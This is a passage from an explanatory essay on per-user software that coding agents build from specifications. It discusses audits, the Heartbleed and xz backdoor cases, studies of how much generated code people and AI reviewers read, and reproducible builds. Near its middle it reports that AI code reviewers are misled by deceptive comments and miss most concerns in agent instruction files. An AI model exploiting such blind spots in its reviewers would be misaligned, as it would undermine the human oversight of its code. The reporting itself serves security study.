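# Verifying software that an AI agent builds anew for every user

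## Software that a coding agent completes on each user's machine

Most software reaches its users as copies of one program, made from source code (text in a programming language that people can read and edit) written by a company or a group of volunteers. Shared source, meaning one published body of code from which all users' copies come, has long been normal for both commercial and open-source software.

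During 2026, a number of projects started to publish a written description of a program, or a small working core with written instructions, and have each user's coding agent produce the rest. A coding agent is a large language model plus the program around it (the harness) that lets it read files, run commands and write software; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The result is a per-user build, a copy whose source code an agent wrote or altered for one installation. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) describes a possible future in which companies ship a specification instead of an application and each local version differs slightly.

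Reviewers can learn something about every user's copy of a program by reading the source code those copies share. If an agent completes each copy separately, a reviewer who has read one needs a further argument to claim that the others are safe or correct. How strong that argument can be depends on what the copies still have in common, which depends on when in development the agent starts work.

### From specification to running copy

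A program passes through four forms:

specification → source code → compiled program → running copy

A specification states what a program must do, in prose, examples or formal logic. Source code states how the program does it. The compiled program expresses the same computation as processor instructions, and the running copy is that program running on one machine, with that machine's settings and data. In practice, specifications often describe the "how" as well. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 1,000 documents that 77.6% of the specification files in active, popular repositories also contain implementation detail, such as class names or library versions.

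A compiler is an ordinary program that translates source code into a compiled program by fixed rules. The definition of the programming language specifies what each line means. Two compilers may produce different instructions for the same line, but a user can require both to preserve that meaning.

A coding agent works one step earlier, writing the source code from the specification. It chooses any details the specification leaves out, such as the file layout, error messages or which library to use. It usually also compiles and tests the code, editing it until the tests pass. Generated source is the code that the agent produces this way for one per-user build.

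Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, writes the agent's step as a function F of two arguments, a specification s and an agent, whose value is a program that satisfies s. In the experiment behind the notation, s was a 926-word description of a simple coding agent. Claude Code turned it into a working Python file on a one-line prompt. The new agent then received the same 926 words and the same prompt, and wrote a second working agent:

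agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus concludes that the implementation is disposable, since anyone who keeps s can regenerate the program at any time. The notation slightly overstates how repeatable this is, because a function has one value for given arguments, whereas an agent may write a different program each time it works from the same text. The link between agent₀ and agent₁ is a manual check of each against s.

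Some forms can also be missing from the chain. Ruby programs normally run through an interpreter and leave no separate compiled file to inspect. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had agents write LLVM IR, a notation close to machine instructions, directly from a specification. Di Santi asks why generated code should be written in a language made for readers if nobody is going to read it.

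### Code generators before language models

Programmers generated source code from higher-level descriptions for decades before agents could. Di Santi traces the practice from fourth-generation languages and "computer-aided software engineering" tools to GeneXus, a platform whose users maintained a model of their data, business rules, transactions and reports. GeneXus turned the model into Cobol, Java, C# or RPG code, which its users did not read. Narrower generators are in routine use today. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) mentions server code generated from OpenAPI descriptions of web interfaces, and certified code for embedded devices generated from Simulink models. It uses the term "spec-as-source" for the rule that people edit only the specification, and argues that specification and code can never diverge under this rule because every change goes through the generator.

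The argument is sound for GeneXus because its generator was a fixed, deterministic program, so the same model always gave the same code. Anyone with good reason to trust the generator had good reason to trust the code it produced for every customer. But the generator was limited to models in its vendor's own format. A coding agent accepts plain prose about almost any subject, and nothing in how it is built guarantees that the code matches the prose. Frequent regeneration does not provide that guarantee.

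The assurance then has to come from checking the program after the agent has generated it. Di Santi writes the specification as S = (R, C, I, T, O), for requirements, contracts, interfaces, tests and operational objectives, and replaces correctness by construction with the condition V(A, S) = PASS, where A is the generated program and V is a validation process outside the agent. A pass gives assurance only about what V examines. For the library used as the running example below, V is mainly a list of 125 inputs and outputs.

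### Specifications without code

That library is whenwords, which Drew Breunig, a writer on software, released in January 2026. A library is a package of functions for use inside other programs, and this one turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". It contains no code. Breunig (2026), in *whenwords*, describes five functions:

- `timeago` converts a timestamp into a phrase relative to some reference time.
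- `duration` writes a number of seconds as "2 hours, 30 minutes".
- `parse_duration` does the reverse.
- `human_date` gives "Yesterday" or "March 5", depending on how far off the date is.
- `date_range` shortens a pair of dates to a form like "March 5–7, 2024".

Three files take the place of the missing code. SPEC.md, about 500 lines long, describes the required behaviour. The file tests.yaml holds conformance tests, which pair published inputs with the outputs that every implementation must produce. There are 36 tests for `timeago`, 26 for `duration`, 33 for `parse_duration`, 21 for `human_date` and 9 for `date_range`. INSTALL.md contains a short prompt for the user to paste into a coding agent after filling in a programming language and a location. Breunig calls whenwords a "ghost library" in INSTALL.md.

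This approach works, at least for software of this size. In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig reports versions of whenwords in Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, plus one as Excel formulas, and found no language in which Claude failed at the first attempt. A documentation site for whenwords has a JavaScript version to try in the browser. In *whenwords Esoteric Languages*, Willison (2026) added versions in LOLCODE and Rockstar, two joke languages, and in the low-level WebAssembly Text.

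Attractor applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It comes from StrongDM, whose AI team builds software for managing user permissions under the rule that people neither write nor review the code. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes Attractor as the coding agent at the centre of that operation. It runs a project as a graph in which each node is a phase of work, such as "implement" or "validate", and each connection has a plain-English condition that a language model evaluates before the work moves on. The public repository, StrongDM's *Attractor*, consists of three specification documents, and its readme gives a one-line prompt that asks an agent to implement them. Monperrus counts about 34,900 words in the text. StrongDM's *AttractorBench* (2026), a test of how well agents build the system, breaks the text down into roughly 2,150 lines for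 a library that calls models from several providers, 1,450 for the agent's working loop and 2,080 for the engine that runs the graph.

The StrongDM website lists 18 community projects based on these documents, in a dozen languages. They also differ in what they include and where they run. The C version compiles to a static library and a command-line program, a Java version adds a web dashboard and an interface with 37 endpoints, and another project runs on Kubernetes clusters.

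OpenAI's Symphony, released in March 2026, assigns coding agents to the open tasks on a project board and restarts them when they crash. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* that Symphony is technically just a SPEC.md file, though the repository also contains a program. OpenAI's readme offers two ways to run Symphony. The first, "Make your own", is a one-sentence prompt for the reader's favourite coding agent, and the second is an experimental reference implementation written in Elixir. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* reports that OpenAI does not position Symphony as a standalone product.

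Symphony's code came before its specification. Its creator explains in frantic.im's *Building Symphony* that the specification began as an extract of the useful ideas in the Elixir code. Codex then implemented the specification in several languages (allthings.how names TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python), and the creator evaluated each version and filled the gaps in the specification. Some of its contents therefore come from actual use, such as a limit on how many turns a model may take before its session restarts, which keeps the model from getting stuck in a loop. The specification deliberately leaves other matters open, including how much an agent may do without approval.

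### One library, two installations

Suppose two users install whenwords, one by asking Claude Code for a Ruby version and the other by asking Codex for a Rust version. Both agents read SPEC.md, turn tests.yaml into a test file in the chosen language, write the five functions, run the tests, and correct the code until all 125 pass.

| Link | Claude Code, Ruby | Codex, Rust | What the copies share |
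|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | SPEC.md, tests.yaml | SPEC.md, tests.yaml | Everything, if both users have the same version |
| Source code | Ruby functions and a Ruby test file | Rust functions and a Rust test file | The five functions and the behaviour that the specification fixes |
| Compiled program | No separate file; an interpreter runs the source | Machine code for one type of processor | Nothing |
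| Running copy | Part of the first user's application | Part of the second user's application | Correct answers to the 125 tested inputs |

The top row needs qualifying because Breunig's prompt includes no version number and the repository changed as late as 20 January, twelve days after its creation. Two users a fortnight apart may therefore start from different texts. The bottom row also needs qualifying because each agent writes its own test file, so "all tests pass" is only as reliable as the agent's translation.

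One programmer's Ruby implementation of *whenwords*, published as a package, illustrates what goes into the second row. According to its Ruby Toolbox page, it accepts Unix timestamps, three of Ruby's own date and time types, and dates as text. It also has its own error classes, a command-line tool and instructions for using it with the Rails web framework. A Rust version could not have the same error classes, since Rust functions normally report failure through the value they return.

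The same page lists the exact thresholds for `timeago`, which returns "just now" for up to 44 seconds and "1 minute ago" for 45 to 89 seconds. A copy that switches at 50 seconds instead would fail the tests only if one of the 36 published `timeago` cases falls between 45 and 49 seconds.

Two users who both chose Ruby and Claude Code would have more similar source code, but not identical code. The code would be identical if both installed the published Ruby package, because whenwords would then be an ordinary library that comes with its code.

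### A small core and its skills

NanoClaw, a personal AI assistant that people reach through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, does ship code. OSSInsight, in *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026), counts it among four from-scratch rewrites of OpenClaw, a much larger assistant. NanoClaw's maker deliberately left out most features. Cohen (2026), in *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)*, explains that a user who wants one runs a "skill", which consists of written instructions for the coding agent and code files that serve as a reference implementation. The agent reads the instructions, merges the reference code into the user's own copy of the source, and resolves any conflicts with the user's earlier changes.

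According to NanoClaw's documentation from March 2026, a feature such as Telegram support is kept on a branch, a parallel line of development in the version-control system git. Applying the skill means merging that branch into the user's fork, a separate copy of the project's source that the user can change. The instruction file typically has one phase for checking prerequisites and asking the user questions, one for making the changes, and one for verifying that the feature works. Other skills, such as those for setup or debugging, contain only instructions.

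By June 2026 NanoClaw had made this a general rule. Every change is a skill, and a user's fork is a list of skills plus a "recipe" for how they fit together. Users can still edit the code directly and have an agent convert the edits into a skill afterwards. NanoClaw's initial installation follows a fixed script and passes control to the agent only when a step needs judgment. Claude is the default agent, but setup also offers Codex.

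Copies of NanoClaw differ for two reasons. First, users choose different skills. With n optional skills there are up to 2ⁿ combinations (1,024 for ten skills), but as long as the branches merge cleanly, each combination consists of published code that anyone, including a reviewer, can assemble again. Second, the agent writes code that exists only in one user's copy when it resolves a conflict or adds something personal. In Cohen's example, a Spotify skill covers only the connection to the service, and one user then asks for control of existing playlists while another asks for a way to change the speed of podcasts.

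### Forks that stay private

An agent can also modify an open-source program whose developers never planned for it. In *The age of personalized software*, Saffron describes using agents to improve the screen-sharing dialog of Hyprland, a desktop system for Linux. The dialog opened on the wrong tab and listed windows by name, without pictures. Somebody had asked for an improvement in 2022, but the project depends mostly on one maintainer, and Saffron estimated that the job would take a specialist about a week. With agents, it took about an hour, including time to fix a crash they had introduced.

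Saffron kept the new dialog in a private fork, calling it "software for one", rather than contributing it to the project. Saffron knows little about the C++ toolkit and display protocols involved, and thought it wrong to make the maintainer spend hours on a security review of machine-written code.

Saffron's wishes went to the agent turn by turn, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that intent stated in a chat is lost when the session ends. Someone who later examines such a fork can compare its source with the original project, but usually lacks the first link in the chain, a written statement of what the change was supposed to do.

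### Reasons for and against

The most common reason for distributing software this way is that each user gets a version that suits them. Symphony's creator at frantic.im wanted people to build the tool in a language they already use, with the extra features only they care about. Cohen also wants to avoid unused code. An assistant with 400,000 lines exposes all of them to attackers, however few features its owner uses, while a NanoClaw copy has a few thousand lines, which Cohen argues is few enough for the owner to read. Breunig is interested in whether one strict set of rules might replace the many small libraries that do the same job in different programming languages. The guide to whenwords also promises "No supply chain". This is true of the library, but the agent that now writes every line comes from an outside supplier.

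Software can suit each user's needs without being a different program for each user. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, told LeadDev that generating customised versions for separate customers "feels way too risky". He would rather let agents write plugins around a standardised, tested core.

Breunig lists five cases in which libraries should still have code. One is performance. A browser needs long tuning against real websites before it can open hundreds of tabs without leaking memory. Another is testing. A fix to SPEC.md that helps the Elixir version may break the Ruby one, so Breunig imagines checking each change with 4 agents in 20 languages. With 125 tests for each of those 80 builds, a library of five functions would produce 10,000 results. The database SQLite has 51,445 tests, which would produce more than four million results across 80 builds. Support is difficult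 because a maintainer can hardly reproduce a fault in code that only one customer has. Updates matter for software like web servers and databases, which need security fixes for as long as they run. The last case is community, because many people who use the same code find and fix more of its faults.

Breunig expects models to improve, and better models may well resolve the performance objection. The objections about support, updates and community are harder to resolve with better models, because all three depend on many people having the same code, and a more capable agent does not make two separately written copies more alike.

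### How far the practice had spread by late 2026

Written specifications for agents are now common. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and 92% of the files first appeared in 2026. These totals overstate serious use, because a single app-generating account produced 13,749 of the repositories, and only 266 repositories passed the study's filters for popularity and sustained work on specifications. These specifications also sit beside ordinary code that everyone can download. Few projects publish the specification alone, and the known examples are whenwords, Attractor and, in part, Symphony. At the end of January 2026, whenwords had 985 stars (GitHub's mark of approval) and 61 forks.

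NanoClaw is much bigger. Trendshift's *nanocoai/nanoclaw* page showed 31,100 stars and 14,000 forks on 15 November 2026, and the company behind the project has raised $12 million. NanoClaw has 45 forks for every 100 stars, against about 9 for QwenPaw, a comparable assistant on the same page, which fits a project that invites people to fork it. Forks are a poor count of working copies, because many may never run and the standard installation downloads the code without creating a fork on GitHub. Growth has slowed to 348 new stars in two months. Of the 363 new forks in that period, 208 came within six days in October, which does not look like steady adoption.

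Private forks can't be counted because they leave no public trace. LeadDev reported in March that building from a specification was becoming common for personal projects, but that professionals were doubtful. Jacy Reese Anthis, who studies human-AI interaction at the University of Chicago, argued in the same report that English precise enough for production software would be no better than code and probably longer. whenwords gives this argument some support, since it needs 500 lines for five functions, although the same 500 lines serve every programming language. Willison wondered whether a significant new open-source project might consist of a specification and a very detailed test suite that works for any language.

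## What auditing shared source guarantees

An audit is a close reading of source code by someone competent to find faults in it, usually with tests and automated scanners. The auditor examines one source text. To conclude from that audit that the program on their own machine is safe to run, a user needs six guarantees, which are easy to confuse because ordinary software tends to provide them together.

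### Six guarantees

- *Sameness* means that a user runs the same program that others run and auditors examined. Two users who install the same release of the published Ruby version of whenwords have it. Two users whose agents each wrote a Ruby version lack it, even if both versions are flawless.
- *Correspondence* means that the running program comes from the text that the auditor examined. Suppose the maintainer of a Rust version publishes clean source but compiles the library from an altered copy. The auditor and all users then hold identical files, and the source that the auditor read is still not what runs.
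- *Conformance* means that the program does what its specification requires. A `timeago` function that returns "just now" after 50 seconds fails, because whenwords switches to "1 minute ago" at 45.
- *No hidden behaviour* means that the program does nothing harmful beyond what its specification requires. A `timeago` that returns every phrase correctly, and also sends each timestamp to a stranger's server, conforms perfectly and passes every test.
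- *Traceability* means that one can later establish exactly which code ran and how it came about. If an invoice showed the wrong date in January, and an agent rewrote the library in February without keeping the old files, nobody can find out which code produced the date.
- *Repairability* means that a fix for a known fault reaches every affected copy. The maintainer of a package can publish a corrected release for users to install. A correction to SPEC.md changes nothing in the functions that an agent wrote from it last month.

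An audit produces evidence only about conformance and hidden behaviour, and only for the source the auditor examined. Sameness and correspondence extend that evidence to other people's machines. Traceability and repairability limit the damage from whatever the auditor missed.

### The argument from an audit to a copy

People who say that a program is safe because experts have audited it rely on an argument with four premises:

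1. Someone competent read the source closely enough to find serious faults and hidden functions.
2. The user's copy came from that source.
3. The tools that built the copy were honest.
4. If the reader missed something, the fix will reach the user.

It follows from these premises that the user can trust the copy, but only to a degree, because no reader finds every fault. Premise 4 is meant to compensate for this weakness in premise 1. It also requires some traceability, because users who do not know which version they have cannot tell whether a fault affects them. Few users check any of the four premises themselves. Most rely on a project's reputation instead, and two well-known cases show how much that can mislead them.

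### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a fault in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat", a short message that keeps an encrypted connection open. One computer sends some data and states its length, and the other sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. According to Communications of the ACM, an attacker could send an almost empty message, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive roughly that much adjacent data from the server's memory. In tests after the disclosure, one researcher extracted a server's private key with 2.5 million requests and another with 100,000.

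Anyone could have read the faulty code, but its author, Robin Seggelmann, told the press that both he and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it had failed to notice the missing check (The Register, 2014). The fault remained for more than two years after the code was first implemented in December 2011. *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*, in MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of them full-time, and had received $2,000 in donations in the previous year. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, told CNN that none of its income paid for code review or audits.

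So premise 1 was weak in a library that much of the internet depended on. The other premises were stronger. Users ran the code the project had published, and one corrected release fixed the fault for anyone who installed it, though server operators also had to replace their certificates. But sharing the same code had also spread a single mistake to servers all over the world.

### The xz backdoor

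XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used across Linux systems. In 2024 it contained a backdoor, a hidden function that gives an attacker access. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparations back to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Jia Tan went on to send useful patches. Other accounts, probably fake, complained by email that the project's founder was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan could change the repository directly by the end of 2022 and began publishing releases in March 2023.

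The attacker hid the backdoor in two places. One was the public repository, where the attacker added the malicious machine code in February 2024 inside files that looked like test data. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for testing, and the project's readme had long explained that many of them were made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves. Reviewers could see these files but had little reason to examine them.

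The code was activated by an altered version of a standard build script, which was in the release archive from which Linux distributions commonly build but not in the repository. Release archives often include extra scripts of this kind, so its presence did not look suspicious. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the script unpacked the hidden code from the test files during the build and inserted it into the compression library. It did this only on 64-bit x86 Linux, with particular build tools, and when someone was making a Debian or RPM package. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to hinder investigators. On several distributions, the program that accepts remote logins (sshd) loads this library indirectly. In sshd, the inserted code replaced a function for checking login keys with the attacker's own, which let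 the attacker run commands without logging in.

An auditor who had read all the program code in the repository would have missed the activating script, because premise 2 was false. Premise 1 was also false for the test files. The compiler worked correctly, but it received malicious build instructions.

Andres Freund found the backdoor by running the software. Remote logins on a Debian test system were using a lot of processor time, and a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool also reported errors. Freund, who is not a security researcher, traced the symptoms to the library and announced the result on 29 March, five weeks after the release.

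The response was quick because the affected systems had the same code. Freund's finding applied to every machine with xz version 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 built in the targeted way. Red Hat gave the problem one public identifier, CVE-2024-3094, another developer wrote a script to detect affected copies, and Debian returned to an older version the day it heard from Freund. Few stable systems had adopted the new versions by then. The first two premises of the audit argument had failed, but people could still trace the affected copies and repair them.

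### What a per-user build removes

When Claude Code writes a Ruby version of whenwords for one user, nobody else has read the source, so premise 1 is false unless that user reads it before running it. Others may have read SPEC.md, but they can only vouch for the specification.

Premise 2 holds only in part. The running copy clearly came from the source on the user's machine, and there is no release archive for an attacker to alter as Jia Tan did. It may therefore be easier to establish that the program matches its source than with ordinary software. But no auditor has seen that source, and users no longer share the same one. Premise 3 now has to cover the coding agent as well as the compiler.

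Premise 4 fails for generated source unless the owner or an agent carries each fix over. There is also no established way to announce a flaw in such code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds that AI-generated code has no equivalent of the CVE system, which gives known vulnerabilities in software products a public number. It suggests reports tied to model versions and types of prompt, because a model may repeat the same flaw in many projects built from similar prompts.

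Different code does give some protection, since one altered archive could not have reached every Linux system if each had its own compression library. But Freund's slow login would then have been evidence about only one machine, and the detection script would have had no shared code to search for.

### Audit hours per user

Sharing code also makes auditing affordable. Let H be the hours that one audit takes, N the number of users, and K the number of different codebases they run. The cost is then

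hours per user = K × H / N

If 1,000 users run the same codebase, a 40-hour audit works out to 2.4 minutes per user. If each user runs a different codebase, auditing them all takes 40 hours per user and 40,000 hours in total, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

The formula assumes that users split the cost of an audit, but OpenSSL's users didn't. Each of them could benefit from an audit that someone else paid for, so each had a reason to wait. Someone who owns the only copy of a program can't wait for another user to audit it, which is one reason to take the opposing view seriously.

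### The case for reading one's own copy

Cohen (2026), in *Don't trust AI agents*, gives further reasons to prefer a NanoClaw copy that its owner can read to OpenClaw, which has 400,000 lines of code and more than 70 dependencies (outside packages that it needs). Cohen writes that OpenClaw took only weeks to write and that nobody has reviewed all of it. Very large programs can be trustworthy if a company like Google reviews them, as with the Chromium browser, but most open-source projects depend on being small enough for volunteers to read. NanoClaw had about 3,000 lines in February 2026, which Cohen says a competent developer can review in an afternoon. Owners also see the code for each new feature before their agent merges it. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, liked NanoClaw for much the same reason, estimating that its core had about 4,000 lines, few enough for one person to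 understand (Willison, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*).

Cohen is right that a small program is easier to read. But if reading time is proportional to length, auditing one shared program of L lines takes less time per user than auditing a separate copy of l lines for each user once there are more than L / l users. With Cohen's figures, that is 400,000 / 3,000, or about 133 users.

NanoClaw has also grown. In October 2026 its website listed about 29,300 lines, against 434,453 for OpenClaw, which lowers the threshold to about 15 users. The site still gave "an afternoon" as the time needed to understand the code, which over four hours means reading two lines per second. According to the site, prospective owners do not need to know how to code. The core also relies on 12 direct dependencies and, according to Cohen's post, leaves much of the work to Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper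 around Claude Code, so someone who reads every line of NanoClaw still misses much of the code that runs.

In NanoClaw's favour, its copies share a core, so users who leave that core unchanged can share the work of auditing it and read only their own additions. Cohen also doesn't rely on reading alone. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which restrict them to files the owner has explicitly made available and so limit the harm from faults that no one finds. Still, the claim about auditing depends on owners actually reading their copies. If an owner spends an afternoon reading a small copy, that is worth more than a shared audit that would take less work but never happens.

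### How much generated code people read

Most of the evidence is about professional and open-source developers, who have more skill and more reason to review code than somebody installing an assistant at home. Even they do not review everything. In SonarSource's *State of Code Developer Survey report*, which covers more than 1,100 enterprise developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before committing. SonarSource sells checking tools, so it benefits from worrying results. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) is more reassuring. Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, but 36% of respondents said they review all of an agent's output and never let it finish a task without them. Another 24% said they review most of the output.

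Records on GitHub, where developers submit changes as "pull requests" for others to inspect, suggest less reading than that:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else.
- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged requests from agents and found no visible feedback or reviewer's correction in 79.1%.
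- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found reviews on 71% of agents' requests, but only other agents had reviewed 57.6% of those. People therefore left a review on about 30% of the total.

People can read code without leaving a comment, so these figures probably understate human attention. The trend is also disputed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human work. For 40.1% of agent requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had run the agent, compared with 21.5% for human requests. The result can reverse depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. In a per-user build, the person who ran the agent is usually the only possible human reviewer.

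When people do review code, they seem to look less closely than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source AI projects. It found that by June 2026 reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without detected AI use, so AI authorship does not explain the whole decline.

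Less reading has not led to obvious breakdowns. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. But developers reverse changes when they notice a problem, and they may not notice a backdoor or a leaked password. In *Trust but Verify?* (2026), Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala found that human and automated review together missed 81.1% of the real passwords and keys that had leaked into agent-assisted pull requests. People had put in about two thirds of them. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users usually discover errors only when they inspect the output. Commits that users left almost entirely to an agent introduced flaws detectable by a security scanner at 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits.

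Some owners have good reasons not to read their software's code. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser that agents wrote and Stannard rarely reviews, although an assistant with thousands of installations uses it to decide which commands need approval. The parser has a narrow task, thousands of recorded commands test it in under a minute, and faults show up quickly in use. Like the parser, whenwords has a narrow task and can be tested quickly. A personal assistant has neither advantage, and Stannard says that people should read most AI-written code, especially in applications that handle private data, secrets and connections to other systems.

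### AI reviewers

An agent could do the reading instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents check every change automatically and that people approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable. A thousand separate audits would then no longer take the 40,000 hours of human work calculated above.

The best AI reviewers have become fairly good at finding ordinary bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) gave agents code changes that had introduced bugs, which people later found and fixed, and measured how often an agent named the bug in its first five comments. On open-source projects, the best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. For bugs that human reviewers had missed, the best result was 64.2%, so an agent could add a lot to human review. Performance was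 up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *CR-Bench-v2* that their best systems had a detection rate of only about one third. They tested older models with simpler methods, such as a single request to comment on a change, so Yang and colleagues' results are a better guide to what a current agent can do. Even at a detection rate of 71.9%, if each of a thousand copies contained one such bug, about 280 of the bugs would go undetected. In a shared program, the first user to run into a bug can report it for everyone.

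Both benchmarks measure accidental faults, so they are better evidence about conformance than about hidden behaviour. An attacker tries to mislead the reviewer, and Yang and colleagues saw agents trust misleading descriptions and code comments. Jia Tan relied on people trusting such descriptions too, and published a supposed fix for the memory errors to distract from the real change to the backdoor.

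The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the author. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that review works partly because the reviewer and the author have different assumptions, and that their assumptions differ less when one model does both jobs. An owner can reduce the problem by having another company's model review the code.

AI reviewers do much worse on written instructions for agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three reviewers on such files. They raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised, and caught none of the invented content. NanoClaw's skills are such instructions, and users of a project like whenwords share only instructions and tests.

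## Rebuilding a program to check it, and why an agent's output differs

Users who download a compiled program cannot easily tell whether it came from the audited source. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check by compiling that source and comparing the result with the published file. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same source, tools and instructions always gives a bit-for-bit identical result.

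The same check is unreliable for a coding agent, because the agent will usually write different code when given the same specification again.

### How a reproducible build works

Suppose the maintainer of a Rust version of whenwords publishes both the source and a compiled program. Other people can check the program in four steps:

1. The maintainer records everything that affects the result, which includes the exact source, the versions of the compiler and libraries, and the build commands. Debian, a large Linux distribution, keeps such information in a `.buildinfo` file.
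2. The maintainer removes anything that would vary from one machine or day to another.
3. People with no connection to the maintainer build the program on their own machines from the same record.
4. They compute a hash of their result and compare it with the hash of the published file. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the file changes.

Step 2 takes the most work. *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) names timestamps, freshly generated build identifiers and the order in which a machine lists files as common causes of a mismatch. Compilers may also record the folder where the build ran, so builds from two people's home folders differ. The fixes are simple: using a fixed date instead of the current time, sorting the files, and replacing the folder's path with a neutral one.

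Some causes of differences between builds are harder to find. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, describes a package called condor that contained the version number of the build machine's operating-system kernel. Builds of the search tool grep differed because they downloaded translations from the internet. Arch Linux's rebuilding service reported grep as reproducible, while a user who ran the same service got a mismatch. The project's tools for such cases include a file system that deliberately behaves unpredictably, so that hidden problems show up in testing, and a program that locates the differences between two builds. Reproducible Builds (2026) lists recent changes to both.

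Steps 3 and 4 protect users against a compromised build machine. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) gives the example of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Attackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its product, so reading the company's source would not have revealed it. An independent build from the clean source would have had a different hash.

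### Debian, F-Droid and Python packages

Debian made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian now blocks new packages from entering "testing", the branch that becomes the next stable release, if its rebuilding service cannot reproduce them. Debian also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can request an exception if they explain why they cannot fix the problem.

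Debian packages go through two kinds of test. The first builds each package twice in different environments. For Debian 14 on ordinary 64-bit PCs, Reproducible Builds reports that the two builds match for 36,485 packages (95.4%) and differ for 1,256 (3.3%). The second test rebuilds the files that Debian distributes. In May, Rudra reported matches for 23,731 of the 24,145 packages that are the same for every type of processor (98.29%). Only the second test can reveal a compromised Debian build machine, because the first doesn't check the distributed files.

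Users can also enforce the check themselves. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian machine queries two independent rebuilders about each package before installing it. The installation goes ahead only if the rebuilders confirm the package and everything it depends on.

When F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, publishes an app, it rebuilds the app from source and tests whether the result matches the original. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Nanni and colleagues, who retested 18,904 app versions that had passed this test between 2018 and early 2026. They could still build 83% of the versions, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the total both built and matched. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the build failures, which shows that a program can become impossible to check this way even if its source hasn't changed.

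Python packages are much less likely to rebuild identically. In a study of 12,180 popular releases by Dietrich and colleagues, which the same report covers, one automatic rebuilding tool produced identical files for 15.4% of its rebuilds and another for 19.1%. Few of these mismatches are likely to be attacks. The researchers' own tool, which ignores harmless differences, established that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source were equivalent to the published packages. According to Cannon, Python's package index still has no defined way to make builds reproducible, so publishing a Python version of whenwords there does not by itself let users check it this way.

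### What a match proves

A match shows that the published program is exactly what the stated source, tools and instructions produce. It is not evidence that the source is any good. For example, a faithful rebuild of any OpenSSL version affected by Heartbleed would have reproduced the bug, which was a missing length check.

A rebuild check would also have missed the xz backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt a targeted package from the release archive with the same tools would have run the same altered build script. Li and colleagues have since built a tool that traces released Python packages to the repository versions they came from (Reproducible Builds). A similar comparison of the xz archive with its repository could have exposed the script, but not the malicious code in the test files.

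The tools also have to be trustworthy. People can reproduce a compromised build without noticing, as Muto and Suzaki point out in a paper that Reproducible Builds summarises. If they all use the same malicious compiler, they all get the same malicious program. Compiling with a second, independent compiler can expose this.

### Why an agent writes different code each time

Two builds of the same source usually differ only in incidental details, such as a date, but two runs of an agent can produce different programs. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* gives the example of asking a model to add error handling to a function. The model might catch exceptions, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log, and it might do something different the next time.

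Monperrus wrote the agent's step as F(s, agent), where s is the specification. For F to have only one possible result, it needs more arguments:

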